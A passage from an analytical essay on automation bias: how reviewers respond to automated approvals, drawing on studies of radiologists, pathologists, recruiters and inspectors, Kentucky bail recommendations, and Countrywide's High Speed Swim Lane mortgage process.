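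Two further scenarios are more directly about approvals, because in some versions the computer gave an explicit all-clear. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. When the computer called for a shutdown and the gauges looked normal, the students followed the computer about 68 percent of the time. When the gauges indicated overheating and the computer reported, even after a recheck, that all systems were fine, they followed it about 31 percent of the time. Students showed a similar preference for acting when they imagined a car with possible engine trouble, provided they could safely stop.

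Skitka describes this as a bias towards action, though much of it may be sensible. If the two sources are about equally reliable, needlessly cutting off some customers' electricity is better than releasing radioactivity, and the students' preference for shutting down was weaker when the story ruled out a health hazard. Whatever the reason, a false all-clear had less influence than a false alarm once people saw the contrary evidence. The students' choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that an approval does most of its harm before the reviewer finds the problem.

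Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that automation bias and complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working, both depend on how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people take attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. They may look at the right instrument without taking in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not prevent it. The joystick results fit this account poorly, since attention the students saved on the gauges should have improved their tracking. The students may simply have made less effort overall.

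### Radiologists and pathologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

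| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gap is very large, though smaller among the more experienced radiologists. It does not measure anchoring alone, because the radiologists never read the images without a suggestion. It also does not separate anchoring from justified trust. Ten correct suggestions in a row are a reason to trust the eleventh, and nobody told the radiologists that the system was about to get worse. The inexperienced group would nevertheless have done better by copying every suggestion. At the rates in the table, they would have rated about 62 percent of the last 40 images correctly, compared with 70 percent if they had copied the system. Their problem was partly that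 they could not tell which suggestions to reject.

Some of the wrong suggestions gave a category that was too low, which resembles a wrong approval, and others gave one that was too high, which resembles a false alarm. Experienced and inexperienced readers differed most clearly when the suggestion was too high, so the experiment is weaker evidence that experience protects reviewers from wrong approvals.

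Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in their 2012 systematic review of automation bias in health care. They counted "negative consultations", in which a clinician first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the software's wrong one. The rate was 6 to 11 percent in the studies they reviewed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). This measure excludes clinicians who would have been wrong anyway, but it does not prove bias, since even the ideal reviewer of the 9,125 loans makes negative consultations. That reviewer would catch 77 of the 100 bad loans without the software's approval, but only 39 with it. Taking the approval into account is still worthwhile because it spares about 1,700 good borrowers from rejection.

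Rosbach and colleagues applied the measure to 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this once alone and again at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

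A tissue sample needs about 25 percent tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved an estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI, which was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The study's 7 percent rate is those 38 negative consultations as a share of all 560 assisted estimates. The rate among wrong AI estimates must be higher, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right and no such error was possible.

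Changes of side therefore hurt slightly more often than they helped, although a difference of nine could easily be due to chance. Average accuracy, however, improved with the AI. Without time pressure, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, the average errors were 15.3 and 12.2 points.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how much weight the AI's number had in the final estimate. An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would have given the AI a weight of one half. That expert would also have crossed the 25 percent line without fully accepting the AI's answer. In the statistical model, the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44 and the experts' own first estimates 0.55.

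An ideal judge combining two independent and equally accurate estimates would give each a weight near one half. The study therefore shows that the experts moved towards the AI's estimates, but not that they moved too far. Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48, but this increase may have been justified too, because the countdown made the experts' unaided estimates worse and had no effect on the AI's.

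The evidence that experts gave the AI too much weight is stronger in cases where its estimate was further from the truth than their own first estimate. They still gave its estimates a weight of 0.30 in those cases, compared with 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth. The experts could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to ignore the bad. The comparison is imperfect because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and nobody in the study made a second estimate without the AI. Some of the changes in estimates, and some of the 38 reversals, would probably have happened anyway.

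The equivalent of a wrong approval here is a pathologist judging that a sample has enough tumour cells when it does not. Sequencing may then miss a mutation. The 7 percent reported by Rosbach and colleagues also includes mistakes in the opposite direction, so it is not the rate of wrong approvals.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a job much closer to a downstream reviewer's. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and decided whether the greenhouse gas figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. A worker who marked one of those four figures as correct had approved a bad case after seeing the AI's answer.

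Half of the workers only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while the other half also had to enter the right value. The second group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the first group, but this small advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work made the workers more lenient without making them noticeably worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasise the wrong figures that got through and leave out that these workers also rejected fewer correct ones.

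Anchoring cannot explain the difference, because both groups saw the same suggestions. The more likely reason is that rejecting a figure took longer than accepting it. The extra time matters to the worker, but an ideal reviewer would not weigh it against a mistake in the data. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how much the suggestions themselves influenced people.

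The experiment also provides evidence against a simple effect of first impressions. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, yet both groups judged the remaining seven about equally well. An ideal reviewer who had spotted three mistakes in a row would have become stricter. The workers may not have spotted them, since nobody told them which answers were right, or they may have judged each table independently.

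The workers' knowledge also strongly affected which errors they missed. They caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many of them might have missed those rule errors even without an AI figure on the screen. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect accuracy.

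### Are the laboratory error rates realistic?

Critics often object that experimenters make the software fail far too often. The flight aid failed on 12 percent of events, the mammography suggestions on 30 percent of the test images, and the greenhouse gas figures on four of the seven scored tables. In the worked loan example, only 1.1 percent of the approved files are bad. The share of decisions that go wrong in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of the share that would go wrong in a lender's office.

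The share of wrong verdicts that people miss is a separate measure, and frequent errors do not obviously raise it. People who see many mistakes have more reason to check and more practice at finding them, and the students in the simulator were also explicitly warned that the aid could be wrong. Reviewers who see one bad approval in a hundred files may miss a larger share, if rare errors make them less careful.

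Other features of the experiments probably do exaggerate the problem. Students in a simulator risk nothing by being wrong. The pathologists had none of the clinical background they would normally have, and they saw explanations of the AI's estimates, which may have encouraged them to trust it. The false fire warning and the wrong instructions in the simulator were calls to act, and people in the reactor scenario followed those much more readily than a false all-clear. The rates from these experiments should not be applied to underwriters who have already found something wrong in a file.

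The unannounced events are a better guide to problems that the underwriter still has to find. If a reviewer of the 9,125 loans missed 41 percent of the 39 bad ones that an ideal reviewer would catch, 16 more bad loans would get through. That is less than 0.2 percent of the files, and few lenders would notice an increase that small in their overall error rate.

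## The view that an approval puts pressure on the reviewer

People who hold the pressure view argue that an automated "accept" makes it harder for a reviewer to refuse a loan, whatever the reviewer believes about the borrower. If they are right, training underwriters to spot bad loans will do little good, because underwriters already spot them.

### Blame, contracts and pay

A lender can find out that a reviewer approved a bad loan, but not that a reviewer turned away someone who would have repaid. If a borrower defaults, the lender can pull the file and check who signed it. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) describes the same imbalance in mental health care and bail decisions, and suggests that it may push people to be too harsh. An automated approval weakens that pressure, because a reviewer who signs a bad loan can blame the software.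 Some of the leniency that follows an automated approval may therefore correct a tendency to be too cautious.

People also fear being blamed for overruling a machine. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime. People were angry partly because the bail was too low for the defendant's risk assessment. An underwriter who rejects a loan the system approved is instead being stricter than the machine, and mistakes of that kind stay hidden. The underwriter probably has more to fear from colleagues who wanted the loan to close than from a later inquiry.

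Contract waivers that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac attached to their software could make an approved loan safer for the lender, but the waivers had limits. Witnesses from the two companies testified in 2013 that the companies had never waived the basic promise that each loan was of "investment quality", according to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015) in a fraud case against the lender Countrywide. Countrywide's manual defined an investment-quality loan as one with adequate security, made under the company's rules to a borrower who could be expected to pay on time.

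The witnesses had a motive to insist on the promise, since the government was presenting their employers as victims. But Bank of America, which took over Countrywide, later reached a multibillion-dollar settlement with Fannie Mae over demands to buy back loans, including some that Countrywide's software had accepted. An "accept" therefore gave lenders partial relief at most, and it protected the company rather than the underwriter who signed. Underwriters would feel the effect only through their managers, who might spend less on reviewing loans they never expected the company to have to buy back.

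Pay affects the individual more directly. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each loan that closes loses money by rejecting one, and a reviewer with a quota loses time by sending a file back. Even a little extra work can matter. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, online workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected.

### A model of costly disagreement

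*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decisions in which a recommendation changes both what a person believes and how much they lose from a mistake. In the model, the software and the person each have information about a case that the other lacks. The software recommends either a risky choice, such as releasing a defendant, or a safe one, such as jail, and the person then decides. The person and their employer agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, but the person suffers an additional loss, Δ, after a mistake that went against the recommendation.

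For a loan that the software has approved, the additional loss applies to wrong rejections. The rule for an ideal reviewer then becomes:

*reject when the likelihood ratio > (odds that the case is good) × (cost of a wrong rejection + Δ) ÷ (cost of a missed bad case).*

In the earlier example of 9,125 approved loans, a wrong rejection costs 1 unit, a missed bad loan costs 19, and the right threshold is 4.75. If going against the software makes a wrong rejection twice as painful for the reviewer (Δ = 1), the threshold doubles to 9.5. The reviewer then catches about 23 of the 100 bad loans instead of 39, and wrongly rejects 110 good ones instead of 332. The lender's total cost rises from about 1,500 to 1,580. The threshold would also double if the approval halved the reviewer's blame for a bad loan, because only the ratio of the two costs matters.

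The pressured reviewer's results are almost identical to the anchored reviewer's in the same example, so a lender could not tell from its loan records which kind of reviewer it had.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as Δ grows, people follow recommendations more and the employer's losses rise or stay the same. If Δ is very large, people depart from a recommendation only when they are certain, so they make no use of knowledge that is less than certain. The employer may do better to give no recommendation, for example when the software has little information and the person has a lot. Δ has the greatest effect in hard cases, because someone who is sure of the answer does not expect an override to be a mistake.

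The model also implies that software should generally approve somewhat fewer cases if people are too reluctant to go against an approval. It can help for the software to return "don't know" when it is unsure. Freddie Mac instead accepted more loans as its predictions improved.

The additional loss could come from an employer who audits overrides or from the reviewer's own regret. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, and they measure both from a reference point. If the recommendation sets that point, a reviewer could feel pressure even if nobody else is applying it.

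A speed bonus creates a simpler kind of pressure, which the model doesn't include. In the model, reviewers are penalised only for overrides that turn out to be wrong, so a reviewer who is certain that a loan is bad will always reject it. A speed bonus penalises every rejection, including the correct ones. A reviewer may then approve a loan they are certain is bad if the lost bonus matters more to them than the penalty for a bad loan, which may be almost nothing if the employer has stopped punishing bad loans.

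### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A study can separate pressure from information only if it has a recommendation that tells the decision-maker nothing new. Albright found such a recommendation in Kentucky. When police there booked someone into jail, a court employee scored the person on a twelve-question checklist, then phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The score, from 0 to 24, predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Judges could learn whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the exact score.

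A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended that judges not require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Officials calculated the risk the same way as before. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The recommendation followed automatically from a risk level that judges could already learn, so it should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only because they convey predictions.

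Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges did not require money bail from about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, relative to high-risk defendants.

Albright also compared defendants near the cutoff. Those who scored 13 received the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not. Judges also heard "moderate" for defendants who scored 13 and "high" for those who scored 14, and more of those who scored 14 had felony convictions. Albright therefore subtracted the gap between the groups before the law, 6.5 points, from the gap afterwards, 12.7 points. The remaining 6.2 points are a large effect, because judges required no money bail from only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14.

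The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had already used it by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap in bail decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. With this correction, the effect of the recommendation near the upper cutoff is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent. Judges also responded when the risk level could have given them very little information. Among people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share without money bail rose about 15 points from 66 percent.

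Albright thinks judges felt safer being lenient, and told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". During bail reform in New York City, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) likewise describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political demands.

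The Kentucky study is good evidence that the recommendation did more than supply a prediction, but it does not separate the effect of blame from other explanations. Judges may have felt bound to respect the wishes of an elected legislature, or may have learned how the state wanted them to weigh jail against the risk of misconduct. Anchoring could also explain the result, because judges now heard a suggested answer before they decided. To isolate the effect of blame, a study would have to compare judges who face different consequences for the same mistake, such as those who are and are not close to an election. The estimates near the cutoff are also imprecise, since Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law.

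Two other studies that Albright cites leave the same question open. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl found that errors in calculating sentencing guidelines changed the sentences judges imposed. The errors contained no information about the defendants, but judges who did not notice them may have trusted the result. David Hausman found that US immigration officials released about half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so a change in information could explain part of the drop.

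It is also unclear whether Kentucky's judges became too lenient. McLaughlin and Spiess treat the extra adherence to recommendations as harmful because they assume that the person would otherwise weigh the possible harms correctly. Kentucky's legislators evidently thought that judges did not, and wrote the recommendation to reduce the number of people in jail. If judges had been too harsh because they could be blamed only for lenient mistakes, the recommendation moved them towards the right standard by taking away some of that blame.

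Judges also kept much of their independence. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, because the first decision about money bail is only one of the factors that determine who is in jail. After the law took effect, judges still required money bail or detention for roughly half of the defendants for whom the state recommended neither.

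### "We got a DU approve"

In Kentucky a court employee passed on the recommendation, but in mortgage lending the person who cited the approval often had a loan to sell. Tanta (2007) described such exchanges in *FICOs and AUS*. Tanta, a mortgage analyst who wrote under that pen name for the blog Calculated Risk, had checked loans for investors. When Tanta listed a terrible loan as a problem, the company that had made it would reply, "Yeah, but we got a DU approve on that one," referring to Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter.

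Many of these loans were types that Fannie Mae did not buy and had not designed its software to judge. In 2007 its loan limit was $417,000. A 20 percent down payment is a strength in a loan of ordinary size, and the software could count it as offsetting other weaknesses. Traditional underwriters might have considered the same down payment too small for a $1 million loan. The software also assumed that the lender could verify the borrower's income, but lenders often could not do this for loans with reduced documentation. Investors knew about these gaps and tried to fill them with extra rules.

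An approval for a loan that the software was not designed to judge is weak evidence, so it justifies only a small shift. Tanta thought that some lenders understood this and wanted the approval anyway, as a seal to show buyers. The software had little accuracy on such loans, so an investor's reviewer who gave in to the argument would not have been deferring to its accuracy.

Tanta did not give in, so the post is evidence that lenders applied pressure, but not that the pressure worked. It is also one analyst's recollection and does not estimate how often such exchanges happened. Still, it describes a pressure missing from most laboratory experiments, where nobody argues with a participant who rejects the software's answer.

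### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide had its own underwriting software, CLUES, which Tanta considered one of the two most reliable systems for loans outside Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's usual range. By 1993, a loan that CLUES approved could receive funding without further review. But in early 2007 one division, Full Spectrum Lending, still had underwriters check approved loans. The division had specialised in subprime loans, for borrowers with poor credit, and was switching to prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

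The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York described the change that followed. Under the old procedure, a loan processor entered the borrower's details into CLUES. If it returned "accept", the file went to an underwriter, who had to check the data and make sure that the loan met any conditions attached to the approval before the loan could close.

In August 2007 the division introduced a faster process, the High Speed Swim Lane, also known as "the Hustle". After an "accept", the processor who had entered the data now also validated it, cleared the conditions and approved the loan to close. One guiding principle was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward". Managers gave processors this authority before the processors had completed basic underwriting training, although the work included judging whether a borrower's stated income was plausible.

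At the same time, the division introduced bonuses for speed and for the number of loans funded, with a target of thirty loans a month for each processor. Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, also suspended pay cuts for poor-quality work, so processors now lost money by holding up a loan but not by passing a bad one.

Some employees objected. Edward O'Donnell, whose complaint later started the court case, passed on colleagues' concern that the company would "just fund everything and worry about it later". Mairone replied, "sounds like it may work". In November 2007 she ordered that quality reports go only to her, that processors no longer be told about their errors, and that they stop using the checklists that had guided their underwriting. The process ran until May 2008. This account comes from a party defending its victory at trial, but it cites testimony and company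 emails throughout.

### How bad were the loans?

The answer depends heavily on who counted. The figures below come from the government's brief and from Bank of America's *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants* (2015). A loan was materially defective if it was not of investment quality, whether or not the borrower later defaulted.

| Who produced the figure | Loans examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
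| Full Spectrum, early quality reports | Swim Lane pilot loans | More than 40% high risk |
| Full Spectrum, checks before funding | Autumn 2007 | More than 90% with defects |
| Countrywide's quality control, first findings | The division's loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, early 2008 | About 30% materially defective |
| Countrywide's quality control, final findings | Loans the division sold during the Swim Lane period | 4.4% to 9.8% materially defective |
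| The government's experts | Sample of Swim Lane loans | About 43% materially defective |
| An expert for the defence, using the government experts' results | The division's other loans | About 41% materially defective |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Samples of loans bought from all lenders | 18% to 25% with defects |

The 90 percent figure comes from checks before funding, when staff could still fix the problems, so it doesn't mean that 90 percent of the loans Countrywide sold were bad. The government argued that staff left most of the problems unfixed. Bank of America pointed out that the 30 percent figure was preliminary and covered a small subset of loans. The final figures are lower partly because Full Spectrum could dispute the first findings, and it paid its staff bonuses for getting them overturned. But the quality-control group, which made the final decisions, belonged to a separate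 division and received no such bonuses.

To reach its 43 percent figure, the government had a statistician, Charles Cowan, draw a random sample of 600 Swim Lane loans and an underwriter, Ira Holt, review 526 of them. Bank of America objected that at least 11,000 of the 28,882 loans in the sampled pool came from field branches that did not use the Swim Lane. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, left those loans out when calculating the penalty.

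The jury never heard the 41 percent figure. Rakoff excluded comparisons with the division's other loans as irrelevant, because selling other bad loans is no defence to fraud. But this comparison is the most useful one in the table for finding out whether removing the underwriters made the loans worse. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error, which is about four points either way for a simple random sample of 526 loans. With the jury out of the room, Cowan testified to having stopped the review because "we hadn't found a difference between Hustle, non-Hustle". The government maintained that Cowan stopped because finishing would not have materially changed the Swim Lane figure.

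The government also argued that the other loans were a bad benchmark, because Full Spectrum had extended many of the same practices to them, including speed bonuses and using processors in place of underwriters. If so, we can learn little about the old procedure from the comparison. Bank of America replied that the government itself had used other Countrywide loans as the standard of quality at trial. If the bank is right, the underwriters whom the Swim Lane bypassed may not have been catching many bad loans, like the Freddie Mac underwriters whose rejected loans performed as well as the ones they accepted.

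In October 2013 the jury found the bank and Mairone liable for fraud. Rakoff, who had called it "one of the closer cases I've seen in a long time", imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the bank and $1 million on Mairone. The bank argued on appeal that it had at most broken its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that breaking a contract is not in itself fraud. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York reversed the verdict because the government had not proved that Countrywide meant to deceive the buyers when it made the contracts. The court did not have to decide whether the loans were of good quality.

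### An underwriter removed

The Swim Lane is a poor example of an underwriter giving in to software, because the underwriter no longer saw the file. Under the old procedure, an underwriter could disagree with an "accept" and hold up the loan, but under the new one nobody independent could. If the loans did get worse, the loss of that check could explain it even if underwriters' standards stayed the same.

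The processors were reviewers in a sense, since they could still refuse to clear a condition. But they were also checking their own data entry, had little training and earned more by closing loans quickly. Countrywide made all these changes at once, so the defect figures cannot show how much each one mattered. The "accept" determined which loans could skip the underwriter, but the bonuses would have pushed processors to close loans even without the "accept".

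The clearest sign that people approved loans against their own judgement comes from New Customer Acquisition, a group that Mairone had led earlier. It also set funding quotas and let processors clear loans to close. According to the government, managers there sometimes did not let processors go home at night until they had approved a loan, and employees complained that the pressure drove some of them to clear conditions fraudulently. A processor who did that knew the loan did not meet the condition and passed it to satisfy a manager, not because the software had misled them.

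## The view that human review weakens with time

The erosion view is that reviewers gradually stop noticing bad files, unlike a loan processor who knowingly clears one to satisfy a manager. On this view, even someone who starts out free of anchoring and pressure will get worse, because the software's first pass changes the job. The software removes most of the bad files and does much of the searching, and the reviewer is no longer solely responsible for the result. Reviewers may then try less hard, look less attentively, expect fewer faults or lose the skill to find them.

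Some of these changes may be sensible. If the software has improved, reviewers may be right to spend less time on each file and use that time for other work. But a reviewer who has forgotten how to question an appraisal has lost a skill the lender may need.

### Less effort with better software

In a 2020 model by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, an organisation decides whether a person or an AI gets the final say, and the person must make an effort to learn which choice is best. Better AI gives the person less reason to make that effort, so an organisation that needs it may prefer less reliable AI. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does parts of their jobs.

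In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua offers a simpler model. A reviewer can either accept the machine's answer or make the effort to find out the truth, and does so only when the machine's answer leaves enough doubt.

Suppose a thorough check always reveals whether a loan is bad, and missing a bad loan bothers the reviewer as much as doing 33 checks. The reviewer will check any file with more than a 3 percent chance of being bad. Suppose also that 500 of 10,000 applications are bad. Weak software might pass 9,025 good loans and 400 bad ones. About 4.2 percent of those files are bad, so the reviewer checks them all and catches all 400. The better software in the earlier example passes the same 9,025 good loans but only 100 bad ones, or 1.1 percent of the files. The reviewer checks none of them, and all 100 bad loans get through.

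Better software has let more bad loans through, but the reviewer is not necessarily lazy. Catching those 100 loans would take 9,125 checks, or about 91 per bad loan. The checks are worthwhile only if a bad loan costs the lender more than 91 checks do. If it does, the lender could reward reviewers for checking instead of buying worse software.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which applicants had strong enough mathematical ability for an interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, and so knew the right answers. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The table gives estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

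| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI. But recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it is misleading to say that the better AI made recruiters less attentive. The weaker AI apparently made recruiters work harder, perhaps because they had to decide when to believe it.

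The extra time made little difference to the decisions. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, the group with the weaker AI scored 7.37 and the other group 7.16. That difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger than it is. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In Dell'Acqua's data, however, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI. If they had copied every recommendation, about 85 percent of their decisions would have been correct, instead of 74 percent.

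### Sharing the job with a machine

People often work less hard on a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. It is most likely when nobody can tell who did what, and when a partner already does the job well. Someone who reviews files that accurate software has already checked is in a similar position.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch looked for this effect in a simulated factory inspection. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except in a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and for how long. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects.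 Every defect on the first 240 boards was marked, but five of the 24 on the last 80 were not.

Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about 90 percent of each board, took about the same time and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it uncovered, much like pilots and other operators in automation bias research who looked at an instrument without taking in the reading.

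The evidence that human review weakens with time is modest. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test. They also did not report how often each group marked good parts as defective, so the students with the robot may have become more lenient rather than less able to spot defects.

Shared responsibility may not be the cause either. The students with the robot said they felt as responsible for the task as the students working alone did. They had also gone through 240 boards without finding any defect that the robot missed, while the students working alone kept finding defects. To isolate the effect of responsibility, researchers would have to give both groups the same marked boards and tell only one group that a partner shared the job.

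*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) studied the same problem with human partners. In one of the two experiments, 57 people searched noisy images for a letter E, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. Some worked alone, some went first and some went second. Those who went second saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague, although Cymek had scripted them. The marks were correct in the first three quarters of the task and absent in the last quarter.

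The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, so part of the apparent loafing by the second inspectors could be extra effort by the first, who knew that someone would see their work. Once the marks stopped, the second inspectors found about 3.1 of nine targets, about the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. Across the whole task, they raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone.

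Together, the first and second inspectors found about 6.1 of the nine targets, nearly twice as many as one person alone. So a second review can still be worth having even if sharing the job makes the second reviewer try less hard.

### When bad cases become rare

Software that stops most bad cases also makes the remaining ones rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and changed how often one was present. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

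Most of this weakening seems to come from a change of standard rather than a failure of vigilance. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before they reported one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not consistently change.

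The ideal reviewer in the earlier loan example also misses a larger share of bad files when they become rarer. A higher miss rate is therefore a sign of harm only if the reviewer's standard shifts more than that rarity justifies.

Attention may still play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer who misses an error because their mind wandered has not made a sensible adjustment to how rare errors are.

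Another well-known experiment, by David Levari and colleagues (2018), seems to contradict this research. The researchers showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. As bad files became rarer, a loan reviewer who behaved this way would become stricter, rejecting files for flaws that had once seemed trivial.

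The two kinds of experiment differ in whether people are told the right answers. In many of the search experiments, people were told after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Levari's participants received no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep answering "no" without being told they are right may start to doubt their idea of what counts as a "yes" and widen it.

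Later experiments support this explanation. When Lyu and colleagues added feedback to a sorting task like Levari's, people became more reluctant to use the rare category instead of more willing. In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed, feedback after each trial was associated with a larger shift.

The type of task also matters. A search for a hidden target has a right answer that a careful person can find, whereas the boundary between blue and purple is partly a matter of opinion. In recent experiments with road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the usual reluctance to report rare targets but did not reliably make people report them too readily.

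Loan review involves both searching and judging. Looking for a forged pay slip in a thick file is a search, like looking for a faulty joint on a circuit board. Deciding whether an income is plausible, or whether a gap in employment is worrying, is more like judging the colour of a dot. As bad files become rarer, a reviewer could become more lenient about problems that have to be searched for and stricter about those that have to be judged.

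Mortgage reviewers also get little feedback, and it comes late, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how many rare bad loans these reviewers miss. But an automated "accept" on every file is a reminder that bad files are rare, so it may have some of the same effect as feedback.

### Loss of skill

Researchers can detect lost skill only by testing people without the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues did this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the live image. The AI takes over part of the search, but it doesn't give a first-pass approval, because the doctor examines the image at the same time. The clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so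 the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

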